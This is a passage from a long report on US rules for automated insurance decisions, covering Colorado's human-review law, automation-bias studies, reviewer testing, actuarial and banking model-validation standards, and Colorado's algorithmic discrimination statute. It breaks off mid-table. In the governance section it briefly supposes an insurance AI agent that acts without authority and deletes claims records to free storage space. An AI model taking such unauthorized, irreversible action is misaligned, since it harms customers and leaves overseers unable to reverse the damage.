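California's position on approvals is the least clear. DLA Piper's *California implements new AI and software regulations for insurers* (2024) notes that only a licensed professional may make a medical necessity determination, which, read literally, includes approvals. But the law bars software only from denying, delaying or modifying care, so the better reading is that a program may approve it. Treating approvals differently makes sense because an insurer already has a financial reason to look for wrong approvals but not for wrong denials.

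The difference between the Nebraska and Texas wording could matter when a model scores a request as doubtful and a doctor then refuses it. In Nebraska, the insurer can argue that the score was not the sole basis for the refusal. In Texas, the patient can argue that the model made the decision in part, although she would have to show that scoring a request counts as partly deciding it.

These state laws apply only to health care, and they do not cover Medicare Advantage or employers' self-funded plans. If an insurer's software rejects Dana's claim for her dented car, none of these laws gives her the right to have a person decide it.

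### Colorado's definition of a real review

Colorado has gone further in defining what a reviewer must do. Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189 on May 14, 2026, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It covers software that materially influences decisions about insurance, jobs, housing, loans and other important services. It replaces a 2024 AI law that never took effect.

Under Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the reviewer must have authority to approve, change or override the decision. She must also:

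- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- have training for the review;
- not default to the system's output;
- have enough information to understand the output, including its intended use, its limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

A licensed doctor with full authority to refuse would still fail this test if she signed a batch of denials without opening the files. The health insurance laws require the review before the decision, but Colorado's act requires it only after an adverse outcome, if the customer asks for it, and only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

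The state attorney general is writing rules to fill in the details. Under the August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (Colorado Department of Law, 2026), the reviewer should, where feasible, be someone who did not make the original decision and does not work under the person who did. Senior managers may not influence the reviewer's decision, and the company must protect the reviewer from retaliation. The reviewer must respond within 45 days, and the company must suspend the adverse outcome in the meantime where possible. The company must also record when the review took place, what evidence the reviewer had, and whether the reviewer overrode the decision and why.

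The draft forbids the reviewer to use automated decision-making technology in the review. This prevents a second tool from repeating the first one's mistake, but it also makes long files slower to check. However, the act's definition of the technology excludes tools used solely to summarize or organize information for human review, so a reviewer could still rely on a machine-written summary of the file.

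An example in the draft weakens the requirement to consider evidence. In it, a shop's software refuses a customer a store credit card. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly, sees that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, and confirms the refusal without examining the underlying evidence. That may be adequate for a store card, but the same approach would let someone reviewing a claim confirm that two billing codes did not match and stop there, even if the patient's record explained the mismatch.

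How much influence a tool must have for the act to apply is also unsettled. In August the attorney general asked for comments on two standards, which Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, compares. The first depends on whether the reviewer saw the output before deciding, whether she reached the same result, and whether she saw the primary evidence or only the output. The second gives more weight to whether she had the expertise and authority to decide from other information and whether that information mattered much more than the output. According to the blog, companies will probably find it easier to escape the act under the second standard. If it is adopted, a company could cite its reviewer's independence to avoid the act altogether, so the attorney general would need evidence of what the reviewer did.

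The department's revised draft, published on October 6, keeps the January date. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of companies' obligations. The department had offered only to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber has a point that this offer gives companies little to plan around, though the offer also gives customers little to rely on.

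### What the act leaves insurance customers

Most of this will not help people dealing with insurers. The act treats an insurer as complying in its insurance business if the insurer is subject to section 10-3-1104.9 of Colorado's insurance code, the state's separate law against unfair discrimination through insurers' algorithms and outside data.

Customers of these insurers therefore get no right under the new act to a notice that software influenced the decision, an explanation of its role, a correction of wrong data or a human review. They keep whatever rights they have under other laws. The act also lets the insurance commissioner write new rules on notices and disclosures, but it adds no similar power over human review. (Colorado's insurance Regulation 10-1-1 has its own human-in-the-loop rule.)

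An insurer outside this exemption must send the customer a disclosure after an adverse outcome. The disclosure is supposed to explain the right to human review, but the insurance clause does not clearly grant that right. In an example from the August draft, software denies a customer's home insurance claim because of her earlier claims and because of predictions based on where she lives. The insurer must tell her that an automated system was the sole basis for the decision and give those reasons. The example applies only to an insurer that is "subject to" the act, and the draft does not explain which home insurers are.

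Health insurers have a separate exemption. The act's main duties do not apply to organizations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, except in employment decisions. They must still give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies.

Section 10-3-1104.9 is about discrimination, but an insurer can wrongly deny a claim without discriminating against anyone. A tool that applied a policy clause incorrectly to every customer would deny valid claims while treating all groups equally. This weakens the argument for exempting insurers, which is that they already have a specialist regulator and should not have to follow two sets of rules.

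A lawsuit will delay enforcement even against companies that the act covers. In April 2026 Elon Musk's AI company xAI challenged the 2024 act in federal court on free speech and other constitutional grounds, and the US government joined on xAI's side. On April 27 the court approved a pause in enforcement that also covers any replacement passed in the same legislative session, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *xAI v. Weiser*.

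The enforcement pause lasts until 14 days after the court rules on a request by xAI for a preliminary injunction. xAI has 28 days after the final rules to make that request, and by mid-November it had not done so. Even after the pause ends, the attorney general may not investigate or penalize violations that occurred during it. Customers can't enforce these duties either, because the act gives that power only to the attorney general. The act can therefore take effect on January 1 with nobody able to enforce its review requirement.

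### How often people accept wrong advice

Colorado's condition that a reviewer must not default to the system's output is aimed at automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong. Researchers have measured this bias mostly in medical diagnosis.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists sort mammograms into standard categories of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from AI, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions and made 12 of the 40 in the main test wrong.

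| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The radiologists would have made some of these mistakes without any suggestion. Even so, the drop is very large, and it was smaller but still large among those with more experience. The radiologists had first worked through ten mammograms with correct suggestions, which may have built their trust. A claims tool that is usually right would build reviewers' trust in the same way.

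Training doesn't solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a course on using AI. Each physician worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half the physicians got sound advice throughout, and the others got advice with deliberate errors in three cases. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 85% in the first group and 73% in the second. Since the second group got flawed advice in only half its cases, the effect on those cases was probably larger than the 12-point gap. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether the course helped.

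Laws such as Colorado's also rely on the reviewer understanding the output. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested a similar assumption in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), which asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a deliberately biased model cut their accuracy by about 11 percentage points. When the researchers added images highlighting what the model had relied on, accuracy was still about 9 points below the clinicians' unaided level, and the small improvement could have been chance. Other kinds of explanation may work better, but giving a reviewer access to the main factors does not ensure that she will notice a bad factor.

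None of these studies tested insurance reviewers, whose work differs in ways that could change the result in either direction. A medical director looks for reasons to approve or refuse a request, which may be easier than finding a diagnosis from scratch. But she also works for the company that saves money when she refuses, which may make her more likely to do so.

### Workload, order and accountability

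A heavy workload may cause automation bias, since accepting a recommendation is faster than checking it, but the evidence is mixed. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumor cells in images. The experts replaced an initially correct estimate with wrong AI advice at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, although it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. The study is too small to settle the question, and a short deadline in an experiment is much milder than a reviewer's quota of several hundred files.

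The pathologists made their own estimate before they saw the AI's, which may partly explain why the rate was so low. *Who Goes First?* (2022), by Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, tested the effect of this order with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterward, and the extra step did not make them slower overall. However, they were also less likely to agree with the AI when it was right. This may be acceptable for denials, since a reviewer who rejects a sound recommendation to deny gives the patient care that the plan did not have to cover.

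An insurer could show the doctor the medical record and the coverage criteria, have her record a decision, and only then reveal the tool's recommendation. This order would not help if the tool affects the decision earlier, by choosing which cases or which pages of the record she sees. And if the insurer sends her only the cases its software would not approve, she can guess the recommendation before she opens the file.

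Accountability can help too, but its effect depends on what people are accountable for. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students work with an automated aid in a flight simulation. Those who expected to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from following the aid. The task differs greatly from reviewing claims, but the result suggests that insurers should evaluate reviewers on accuracy. The targets that STAT reported at naviHealth would instead hold staff accountable for agreeing with the tool.

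### Measuring what a reviewer catches

If a tool recommends 10,000 denials and 1,000 of them are wrong, a reviewer who catches 20% of the errors lets 800 through, while one who catches 80% lets 200 through. Both reviewers satisfy a rule that a person must make every denial, but the first wrongly denies four times as many patients. The 20% figure is plausible, since the inexperienced radiologists chose the right category in only 20% of cases where the suggestion was wrong.

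An insurer should measure how many correct denials a reviewer overturns as well as her catch rate, because a reviewer who overturned every denial would catch 100% of the errors. Ordinary records don't show either number, since nobody knows which 1,000 recommendations were wrong, but an insurer can estimate both in several ways.

To test how often a reviewer catches wrong denials, the insurer plants files with known answers in her normal work. If she overturns 60 of 100 planted wrong denials, her estimated catch rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about ten points either way. With only 20 planted files, the margin would be about 21 points. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

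The estimate is too high if the planted errors are more obvious than real ones, or if the reviewer recognizes test files and spends more time on them. If the insurer's own staff decide the right answers, the check has the same weakness as the CVS test, which treated staff judgment as correct. Outside physicians could decide them instead, and the insurer could build the test files from closed cases so that no patient waits for a decision.

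A reviewer's reversal rate, the share of recommendations she overturns, is easy to calculate. A rate near zero over thousands of files is a warning sign unless the tool is almost perfect. Higher rates are hard to interpret because they don't show whether she overturned the right recommendations. If 1,000 of 10,000 recommendations are wrong and she overturns 800, her reversal rate is 8%. She has caught 80% of the errors if all 800 were wrong, but only about 8% if she picked the files at random.

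The rate also changes with the quality of the tool. If a better model makes 250 wrong recommendations instead of 1,000, a reviewer who catches 80% of them overturns 200. A reviewer who caught only 20% of the old model's errors would have overturned just as many. Colorado's August draft treats a full reversal as a sign that a review was meaningful. This is reasonable for a single case, but a regulator who used reversals as a target would encourage companies to overturn a few easy cases for show.

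Time logs can prove that nobody read the files before denying the claims. At ten minutes a file, 10,000 reviews take about 1,670 hours, most of a working year for one person. At the 1.2 seconds that ProPublica reported for PxDx, they take three hours and twenty minutes. Longer times don't prove that a reviewer read a file or considered it fairly, because the file can stay open during lunch, and the reviewer can spend ten minutes looking for reasons to support the denial. Averages can also mislead, since nine files at five seconds and one at 99 minutes average about ten minutes each.

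Assuming a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, a ten-minute review costs $25. That is trivial next to the roughly $11,000 that CVS expected to save per denial, but it is a noticeable share of a $350 bill for a vitamin D test. Insurers can plausibly claim that a full review of every small bill would cost too much, but not that a full review of a nursing-home stay would.

An insurer can get a more reliable estimate by having independent physicians re-examine a random sample of the denials the reviewer upheld, much as the inspector general did for Medicare Advantage. In the example, the weaker reviewer upholds 9,800 denials, of which 800, or 8.2%, are wrong, so a sample of 500 would contain about 41 errors. The stronger reviewer upholds 9,200, of which 200, or 2.2%, are wrong, so a sample of the same size would contain about 11. If the physicians also check a sample of the reversals, the insurer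 can estimate what share of all errors the reviewer caught. The physicians should not see the tool's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision, because either could bias them toward the same mistake.

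## How actuaries and insurers test and monitor models

Even a reviewer who catches 80% of a tool's wrong denials misses the other 20%, so patients also depend on how many errors the tool makes. Insurers can reduce those errors by testing a model before they use it and tracking its results afterward. The most detailed US rules for testing and monitoring models come from the actuarial profession, but they apply only to actuaries, and many tools that affect claims have no actuary in charge.

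### What the standards ask of actuaries

The Actuarial Standards Board sets actuarial standards of practice (ASOPs) for the United States. The four that matter most for models are ASOP 56 on modeling, ASOP 12 on risk classification, ASOP 23 on data and ASOP 41 on communications.

Under the Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56*, in effect since October 2020, an actuary should understand a model's purpose, test the model, and validate that its output reasonably represents what it is meant to model. The actuary's report should disclose known weaknesses and any reliance on a vendor's model that the actuary can't fully examine. The actuary must also disclose any material departure from the standard.

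Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56 (ASOP 56) lets the actuary choose how to test a model. It lists possible tests, such as checking formulas, varying key assumptions and comparing predictions with past results, but sets no pass mark. The actuary "may consider" a review by another professional. Two actuaries could therefore test the same pricing model very differently and both comply. Some flexibility makes sense, because a test that works for auto insurance, with its many claims, would be useless for earthquake coverage. Spencer Sadkin of the American Academy of Actuaries also warned state regulators in July 2026 that overly prescriptive rules cannot adapt, according to minutes in the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026). But an outsider who knows only that a model complies with ASOP 56 can tell little about how thoroughly it was tested.

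The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 12* (2005) governs which facts about a customer may affect her price. Under the standard, actuaries should choose characteristics that are related to expected outcomes such as cost. They need to show only a correlation, not that the characteristic causes the cost. For example, if a model links applying for insurance at 3 a.m. to filing more claims, and the pattern holds up in the data, application time meets this part of the standard.

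The Actuarial Standards Board's proposed revision, *Risk Classification*, would add a requirement that actuaries give a rational explanation of why the link is not "obscure, irrelevant, or arbitrary". They would still not have to prove that the link is causal. The draft also says they should consider "unintended bias". Comments closed in May 2024, and the Board's *Ongoing Exposure Drafts* still lists the draft as unadopted.

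The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 23* (ASOP 23) gives guidance on selecting, reviewing and using data. Its definitions distinguish a review from an audit. Slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2017) describe a review as a look at the data's obvious characteristics, and an audit as a formal, systematic examination of accuracy and completeness. A review would catch a driver whose age is listed as 200, but would probably miss a credit record that a vendor had attached to the wrong person's application.

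ASOP 41 covers how actuaries report their work. The Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline explains that an actuary should identify her methods, assumptions and data clearly enough for another qualified actuary to evaluate the result. She can't escape responsibility just by stating that she relied on someone else. Comments on a third draft revision of the standard closed in June 2026. None of this gives Dana a right to see the work, and ASOP 56 does not require actuaries to disclose confidential information.

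The Actuarial Standards Board's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) mentions continuing work on ASOPs 12 and 41 but no revision of ASOPs 23 or 56. The Board adopted ASOP 56, its modeling standard, in December 2019, almost three years before ChatGPT was released.

### When no actuary is responsible

These standards bind individual actuaries, not insurers or software vendors, and ASOP 56 applies only to the extent of the actuary's own responsibilities. Actuaries are usually responsible for prices and reserves. Data scientists, clinicians or a vendor may build a claims tool, and a claims executive may approve it. In that case, no one has a duty under ASOP 56 to test the tool, and the actuaries' disciplinary board cannot discipline anyone for poor testing.

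The insurer must still obey insurance law. In states that have adopted the NAIC bulletin, regulators also expect it to have a written program of AI governance and controls (an AIS Program). An actuary may work with the tool's results, for instance to estimate how much money the company should hold for unpaid claims. Her duty is then to make an accurate estimate, and it can be accurate even if many of the denials behind it were wrong.

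The inspector general found that some claims software errors in Medicare Advantage were basic, such as a wrong setting or a missed update. ASOP 56's list of possible tests includes checking formulas, logic and table references. An insurer could apply the full list to every claims tool without waiting for a rule that requires it.

### Before a model goes live

Testing starts with a statement of what the model is for, and each new use needs new tests. A model that predicts a driver's yearly claims cost may suit pricing. If the claims department later uses it to choose which claims to investigate for fraud, drivers in groups with high claims costs will be investigated more often, although nobody has tested whether they commit more fraud.

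The builders then check the data by comparing it with the source systems, looking for gaps and duplicates, and asking whether past customers resemble future ones. Next, they run a holdout test. From 500,000 past policies, they might set aside 100,000, build the model on the other 400,000, and use it to predict the costs of the 100,000. This exposes overfitting, in which a model fits the data it was built on so closely that its predictions are much worse on new data. A stricter test holds out the most recent year, since the insurer will use the model to predict future costs.

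In this invented result, the builders have sorted the held-out policies by predicted cost and divided them into five equal groups.

| Group | Average predicted cost | Average actual cost | Actual ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest predicted cost | $300 | $320 | 1.07 |
| Second | $450 | $455 | 1.01 |
| Third | $600 | $590 | 0.98 |
| Fourth | $800 | $790 | 0.99 |
| Highest predicted cost | $1,350 | $1,345 | 1.00 |
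| All policies | $700 | $700 | 1.00 |

The last column is the actual-to-expected ratio, which is actual cost divided by predicted cost. A ratio above 1 means the model predicted too little. Calibration is how closely predicted amounts match actual amounts at each level of prediction. It is good here except for a 7% shortfall in the cheapest group. Lift measures how well the model separates expensive customers from cheap ones. One common version divides the actual cost of the top group by that of the bottom group, which here is $1,345 ÷ $320, or 4.2.

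A model can do well on one measure and badly on another. If a programming error doubled every prediction, the order of customers and the lift would stay the same, but the overall ratio would fall to 0.5. A model that predicted $700 for every customer would have a perfect overall ratio but no lift. The tool that predicted 17 days of care for ten very different patients also failed to distinguish between them.

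Next, people who did not build the model should repeat the tests and question its design. US bank regulators use the term "effective challenge" for criticism by experts with enough knowledge, independence and standing in the company to get a model changed. Standing matters because validators can't stop the launch of a flawed model if the head of the product line can ignore their objections.

Whoever approves the model should record its permitted uses, its cutoffs and the results that will trigger another review. The insurer should also record any decision to reject a model. Jason Lapham, a Colorado regulator, told the July meeting that it is important to know when an insurer decided not to use a model, and why.

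Testing a model before launch protects patients only if the insurer counts the errors that harm patients. When CVS tested its approval model, it assigned a cost to wrongful approvals but not to wrongful denials.

### Models that come from vendors

If a vendor refuses to share its model's code or data, the insurer can still run the product on its own closed cases and compare the output with the actual outcomes. The insurer should repeat this test after each update, so the vendor needs to announce updates. According to slides that Edin Imsirovic of AM Best presented to the NAIC in August 2026, contracts often fall short on audit rights, notice of updates and transparency about data.

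An NAIC working group is considering a proposal that would let regulators require vendors to document a model's purpose, inputs, limitations and validation. Insurers would remain responsible for testing the model (PYMNTS, *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*). The proposal covers pricing and underwriting in property and casualty insurance, so it would not apply to a vendor's claims tool.

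### Monitoring and the drift an index can miss

After launch, model drift can make a once-accurate model wrong. Claims costs take months or years to become clear, so insurers also watch for early signs, such as a change in the mix of customers. The population stability index (PSI) measures this change. For each group, the analyst calculates

(new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

and adds up the results. By convention, analysts read a total below 0.10 as stable, 0.10 to 0.25 as a reason to look closer and anything higher as a major shift.

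Suppose an auto insurer's customers used to be 50% low-cost, 30% medium-cost and 20% high-cost drivers, according to its model, and the shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%. The index is (−0.10 × ln 0.8) + 0 + (0.10 × ln 1.5) = 0.022 + 0 + 0.041, or about 0.063. An analyst would usually call this stable. A year later, the claims results look like this:

| Drivers | Old share | New share | Added to index | Predicted cost | Actual cost | Actual ÷ expected |
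|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-cost | 50% | 40% | 0.022 | $500 | $455 | 0.91 |
| Medium-cost | 30% | 30% | 0 | $800 | $960 | 1.20 |
| High-cost | 20% | 30% | 0.041 | $1,400 | $1,300 | 0.93 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 0.063 | $860 | $860 | 1.00 |

Medium-cost drivers now cost 20% more than predicted, perhaps because many of them own a car whose sensors have become expensive to repair. Their share did not change, so they added nothing to the index. The problem does not show in the overall ratio either, because the other two groups cost less than predicted, which offsets the excess. If premiums follow the predictions, low-cost drivers pay about 10% more than their risk justifies.

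The index can also be high when every prediction is still right. If the shares had moved to 20%, 30% and 50%, for example, it would be about 0.55. The index detects changes in the mix of customers, so the insurer needs actual results for each group to know whether the predictions still hold.

The ratio of actual to expected claims is noisy in small groups. With 100 expected claims, chance alone can move the number of claims about 20% either way, so a ratio of 1.20 might be due to chance. With 2,500 expected claims, the margin is about 4%. Dividing customers into many small groups therefore produces many false alarms, but an insurer that uses broad groups misses errors that affect few people.

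If a ratio stays outside its limits, the insurer can adjust the model, rebuild it or restrict its use, and then validate it again. When the insurer retires a model, it should keep the old version, its data and its settings, because nobody can re-examine a case if the model behind it has been deleted. Cases can come up years later. In 2024, for example, the Senate discussed an nH Predict report on a patient admitted in 2019.

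### When the insurer's decision changes the outcome

Monitoring works best when the insurer's decisions do not affect the outcome the model predicts. For example, a driver's premium does not determine whether they crash, but a nursing-home stay can end because the insurer stops paying.

The ten patients in the earlier example need between 8 and 32 days of care, with an average of 17, and the tool predicts 17 days for each. If the insurer ends coverage on day 17 and the remaining patients leave, the recorded stays average 14.4 days. The actual-to-expected ratio is 14.4 ÷ 17, or 0.85, which suggests that the tool overestimates stays. If an analyst then corrects the prediction to 14.4 days and the insurer uses that as the new limit, the next ten patients with the same needs stay 13.0 days on average. Each correction to match the recorded stays therefore reduces the care patients receive.

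UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict's estimates end coverage, and the estimates would have less influence on patients' stays if staff often depart from them. To rule out that influence, an insurer could compare the predictions with the stays of similar patients whose coverage did not depend on the tool. It could also have independent physicians judge how long each patient needed care.

### The banking guidance that insurers borrow

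Insurers often turn to guidance written for banks for a fuller account of validation. The best-known text, SR 11-7, dates from 2011. According to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), the federal banking agencies replaced most of it on April 17, 2026, with new guidance that the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) divides validation into three parts: assessing the model's design and assumptions, comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and monitoring it as conditions change. The timing is flexible, whereas SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of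 law.

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves each bank to decide what controls these systems need. Other AI models remain covered. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* reports that the agencies plan to request information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones. For now, the guidance offers insurers no specific help with the tools they have adopted most recently.

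SR 26-2 also excludes rule-based software from its definition of a model if the software has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A GLM meets the definition, but Cigna's PxDx, which looks up pairs of billing codes, probably does not. An insurer that adopted this definition could therefore test its pricing models thoroughly without ever testing the list of code pairs that triggers its denials.

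The guidance also defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and tells banks to give more attention to models that affect larger portfolios or have a larger business impact. ASOP 56 refers more broadly to "adverse consequences". Wrongly refusing a $350 test saves an insurer money, so an insurer that ranks its models by its own possible losses may put a denial tool near the bottom. Insurers that borrow the bank guidance should also rank models by the harm they could do to customers.

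Neither SR 11-7 nor its replacement has ever bound insurance companies as such, because state insurance departments supervise them. Yet Imsirovic's slides still listed SR 11-7 as the "long-standing model-risk baseline" four months after it was replaced. Insurers probably borrow the guidance because it covers models regardless of who built them, which fills a gap in the actuarial standards, and because consultants and auditors who work for banks can bring the same methods to insurers. An insurer that still follows the 2011 text reviews its models on a stricter schedule than its regulators or the current banking guidance require.

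### From predictions to summaries and actions

Holdout tests and drift indexes suit models that produce a number. Summaries and actions need other controls. Imsirovic told regulators that generative AI creates a new governance problem rather than a harder version of the old one, and that agentic AI changes the problem again. In his account, insurers keep the earlier controls and add new ones:

| Type of AI | What can go wrong | Main controls | Evidence that they work |
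|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Prices or risk selection drift; decisions are opaque or discriminatory | Independent validation, drift thresholds, audit rights over vendors | A monitoring result that led the insurer to change a threshold or limit the model's use |
| Generative | A summary contains invented facts; private data leaks | Records of prompts, limits on data, retesting before updates | Closer review when the output matters more; a test after a vendor's update |
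| Agentic | The system acts without authority; errors build on each other | Limits on tasks, approval for certain actions, full logs, a kill switch | Logs that let staff reconstruct each action; successful tests of stopping and reversing one |

To test a tool that summarizes claims, an insurer could take several hundred closed files whose decisive facts it already knows. The tool would summarize each file several times, because the same input can produce different summaries, and staff would count how often a summary omitted a decisive fact. Sadkin argued that summaries need less governance because the adjuster can check the 10 or 20 notes behind them. She can, but she may never learn what a summary left out unless she checks all the notes, in which case the summary saves her little time.

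When an AI agent handles a claim in several steps, small error rates add up. For example, an agent that gets each of six steps right 98% of the time will complete the whole claim correctly only about 89% of the time (0.98⁶), if the errors are independent. An insurer that tests each step separately could approve all six and still mishandle about one claim in nine.

A model can also become more capable without being changed. Imsirovic cited UK AI Security Institute tests of leading models on simulated cyberattacks, in which using ten times as much computing improved performance by 59% with no retraining. An insurer that gives an approved agent more time, better tools or wider permissions should therefore test the whole system again.

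To decide how much control a system needs, Imsirovic would consider the type of AI, how important the decision is, how much the system does alone, whether the insurer can explain its output, how fast the system can change and how much it depends on a vendor. On his chart, an agent that routes and pays claims needs the strictest governance, and a chatbot that answers common questions needs much less. Gennady Stolyarov, a Nevada regulator, added another factor, whether the company can undo a failure. Staff can correct a chatbot's false answer, but they may be unable to recover claims records that an agent has deleted to free storage space.

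Imsirovic told the NAIC that "a human is in the loop" was the most consistent answer insurers gave to his governance questions, and that he had not seen much documentation. He would look for cases in which a person changed the outcome. This standard is demanding, since a policy document or an unused dashboard would not meet it, but a test with planted errors would be more convincing. His talk did not change AM Best's rating criteria, so it gives insurers no direct financial reason to produce evidence of such cases.

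### Whether a simpler model is safer

In July 2026, representatives of three actuarial bodies discussed generalized linear models (GLMs) with state regulators and only partly supported the argument that simple models need less oversight.

A generalized linear model (GLM) is easier to check than most machine-learning models. Its builder chooses the structure in advance, Sadkin noted, while most machine-learning methods learn it from the data. Dale Hall of the Society of Actuaries compared validating a GLM to turning in math homework, because the actuary can show the data, the calculations and the predictive value. A GLM's arithmetic is also exact, Stolyarov pointed out, whereas a large language model may get a calculation slightly wrong.

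But checking the arithmetic does not explain the multipliers. Henry Liu of the Casualty Actuarial Society said that the transparency of GLMs is overhyped. Once a model has more than about a dozen variables and 100,000 training records, he said, nobody can explain why a multiplier has the value it does, even though anyone can read it. One reason is that variables such as annual mileage and commuting distance tend to rise together. The model can divide their joint effect between two multipliers in many ways, so slightly different data can raise one and lower the other.

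Sadkin added that a decision tree is entirely transparent, since each branch goes left or right. That is true of one tree, but much less true of the hundreds that insurers may combine in a single model.

Simplicity can also cause errors. The GLM in the first example multiplies costs by 1.5 for young drivers and 1.2 for city addresses, so it estimates that young city drivers cost 1.8 times the base of $600, or $1,080. If they actually cost 2.4 times the base, or $1,440, the estimate is $360 too low, and other drivers have to make up the difference. The actuary can add a term for the combination, but only if she thinks to look for it. A more flexible model might find the pattern without that term, but with a greater risk of also finding patterns that exist only by chance.

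A GLM is also only as accurate as its data. Liu recalled reports from two decades ago that credit information could be wrong about 30% of the time. He also described an insurer that judged the shape of his roof from satellite images, and said he would want to know whether it had looked at his neighbor's roof instead. If AI read the wrong roof and passed the result to a GLM, his premium would be based on the wrong house, however simple the formula. According to Liu, companies already use AI-trained GLMs outside ratemaking, so a short table of multipliers may come from a process that is much harder to follow.

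A GLM's main advantage is that it takes less work to check, but customers benefit only if someone checks it. Simplicity alone does not protect them. Cigna's doctors used PxDx, which is simpler than any GLM, to deny claims in batches. Sadkin proposed basing the level of scrutiny on how a company uses a model and how well the user knows it, whether or not anyone calls it AI. By that standard, a GLM that sets prices for two million drivers needs more testing than a neural network that sorts mail.

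## Colorado's law on unfair discrimination by algorithm

A pricing model can predict costs accurately overall and still charge one racial group more than its members cost to insure. Holdout tests and drift indexes do not reveal this unless someone compares the results by race. In 2021 Colorado passed a law meant to make insurers run that comparison. *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2025) calls the law the first of its kind. More than five years later, insurers must keep inventories of their models and report on them every year, but the state has not told them how to test for discrimination.

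### What the statute forbids

The legislature passed Senate Bill 21-169 in June 2021, by 41 votes to 23 in the House and 19 to 13 in the Senate. The governor signed it on July 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021). The law is now section 10-3-1104.9 of the state's insurance code.

*Insurers’ use of external consumer data and information sources* (Colorado Revised Statutes, 2021) contains two bans. The first forbids insurers to discriminate unfairly because of a person's race, color, religion, disability, sex, sexual orientation, gender identity, gender expression, or national or ethnic origin, whether or not they use software. The second forbids insurers to use external consumer data, or algorithms and predictive models that rely on such data, in a way that unfairly discriminates on the same grounds. The second ban operates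 "pursuant to rules adopted by the commissioner", so it depends on the rules the state's insurance regulator writes.

Age and income are not on the law's list of protected classes. A model that charges poor people more breaks this law only if it also hurts a listed class.

Both bans cover marketing, underwriting, pricing, utilization management, reimbursement methods and claims management. An insurer could therefore break the law by using a fraud score that flags too many Black customers' claims for investigation, even if those customers pay fair premiums.

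External consumer data (ECDIS) is outside information that an insurer uses to supplement traditional factors or infer a customer's lifestyle. The statute's examples include credit scores, social media habits, location, purchases, home ownership, education, occupation and court records. Cigna's PxDx compares two codes on a medical bill and probably uses none of this data, so only the general ban would cover it.

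The statute defines an algorithm as a process that "informs human decision making". Read literally, this includes a tool that advises an adjuster but not one that decides alone. Most automated tools would still count as predictive models, because the statute's definition of that term covers any calculation of probabilities from patterns in data. A fixed set of rules that rejected applicants automatically might fall outside both definitions.

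The law exempts title insurance, surety bonds and most commercial policies, though it covers some small-business policies with premiums of $10,000 a year or less. Insurers do not have to test long-established underwriting and claims practices unless those practices are part of a model that also uses external data. Life insurers can keep using medical and family history that has a direct, actuarially sound link to mortality.

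### What an investigator would have to show

Under the statute's definition of unfair discrimination, an investigator looking into an insurer's use of outside data would have to establish four things:

1. The insurer used external consumer data, or an algorithm or model that relies on it, in an insurance practice.
2. The data or model correlates with a protected class.
3. Its use produced a disproportionately negative outcome for that class.
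4. The negative outcome "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses and underwriting costs.

An investigator does not have to prove that the insurer meant to discriminate. Traditional law requires insurers to charge similar prices to people of similar risk. A violation does not have to involve a protected class, so an investigator can check for one without knowing anyone's race. Colorado keeps this standard and adds a comparison between groups.

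In the earlier credit-score example, group A pays $160 more than group B on average. If drivers with the same score cost the insurer the same in both groups, group A also costs $160 more on average, and Colorado's definition probably allows the difference. The law is therefore narrower than a ban on disparate impact, and it can permit an accurate credit score even when one group pays more.

Now suppose that a low score predicts cost less well in group A. The two groups are the same size, and the numbers are again invented:

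| | Low-score drivers | Their average cost | High-score drivers | Their average cost | Average premium | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60% | $1,150 | 40% | $750 | $1,040 | $990 |
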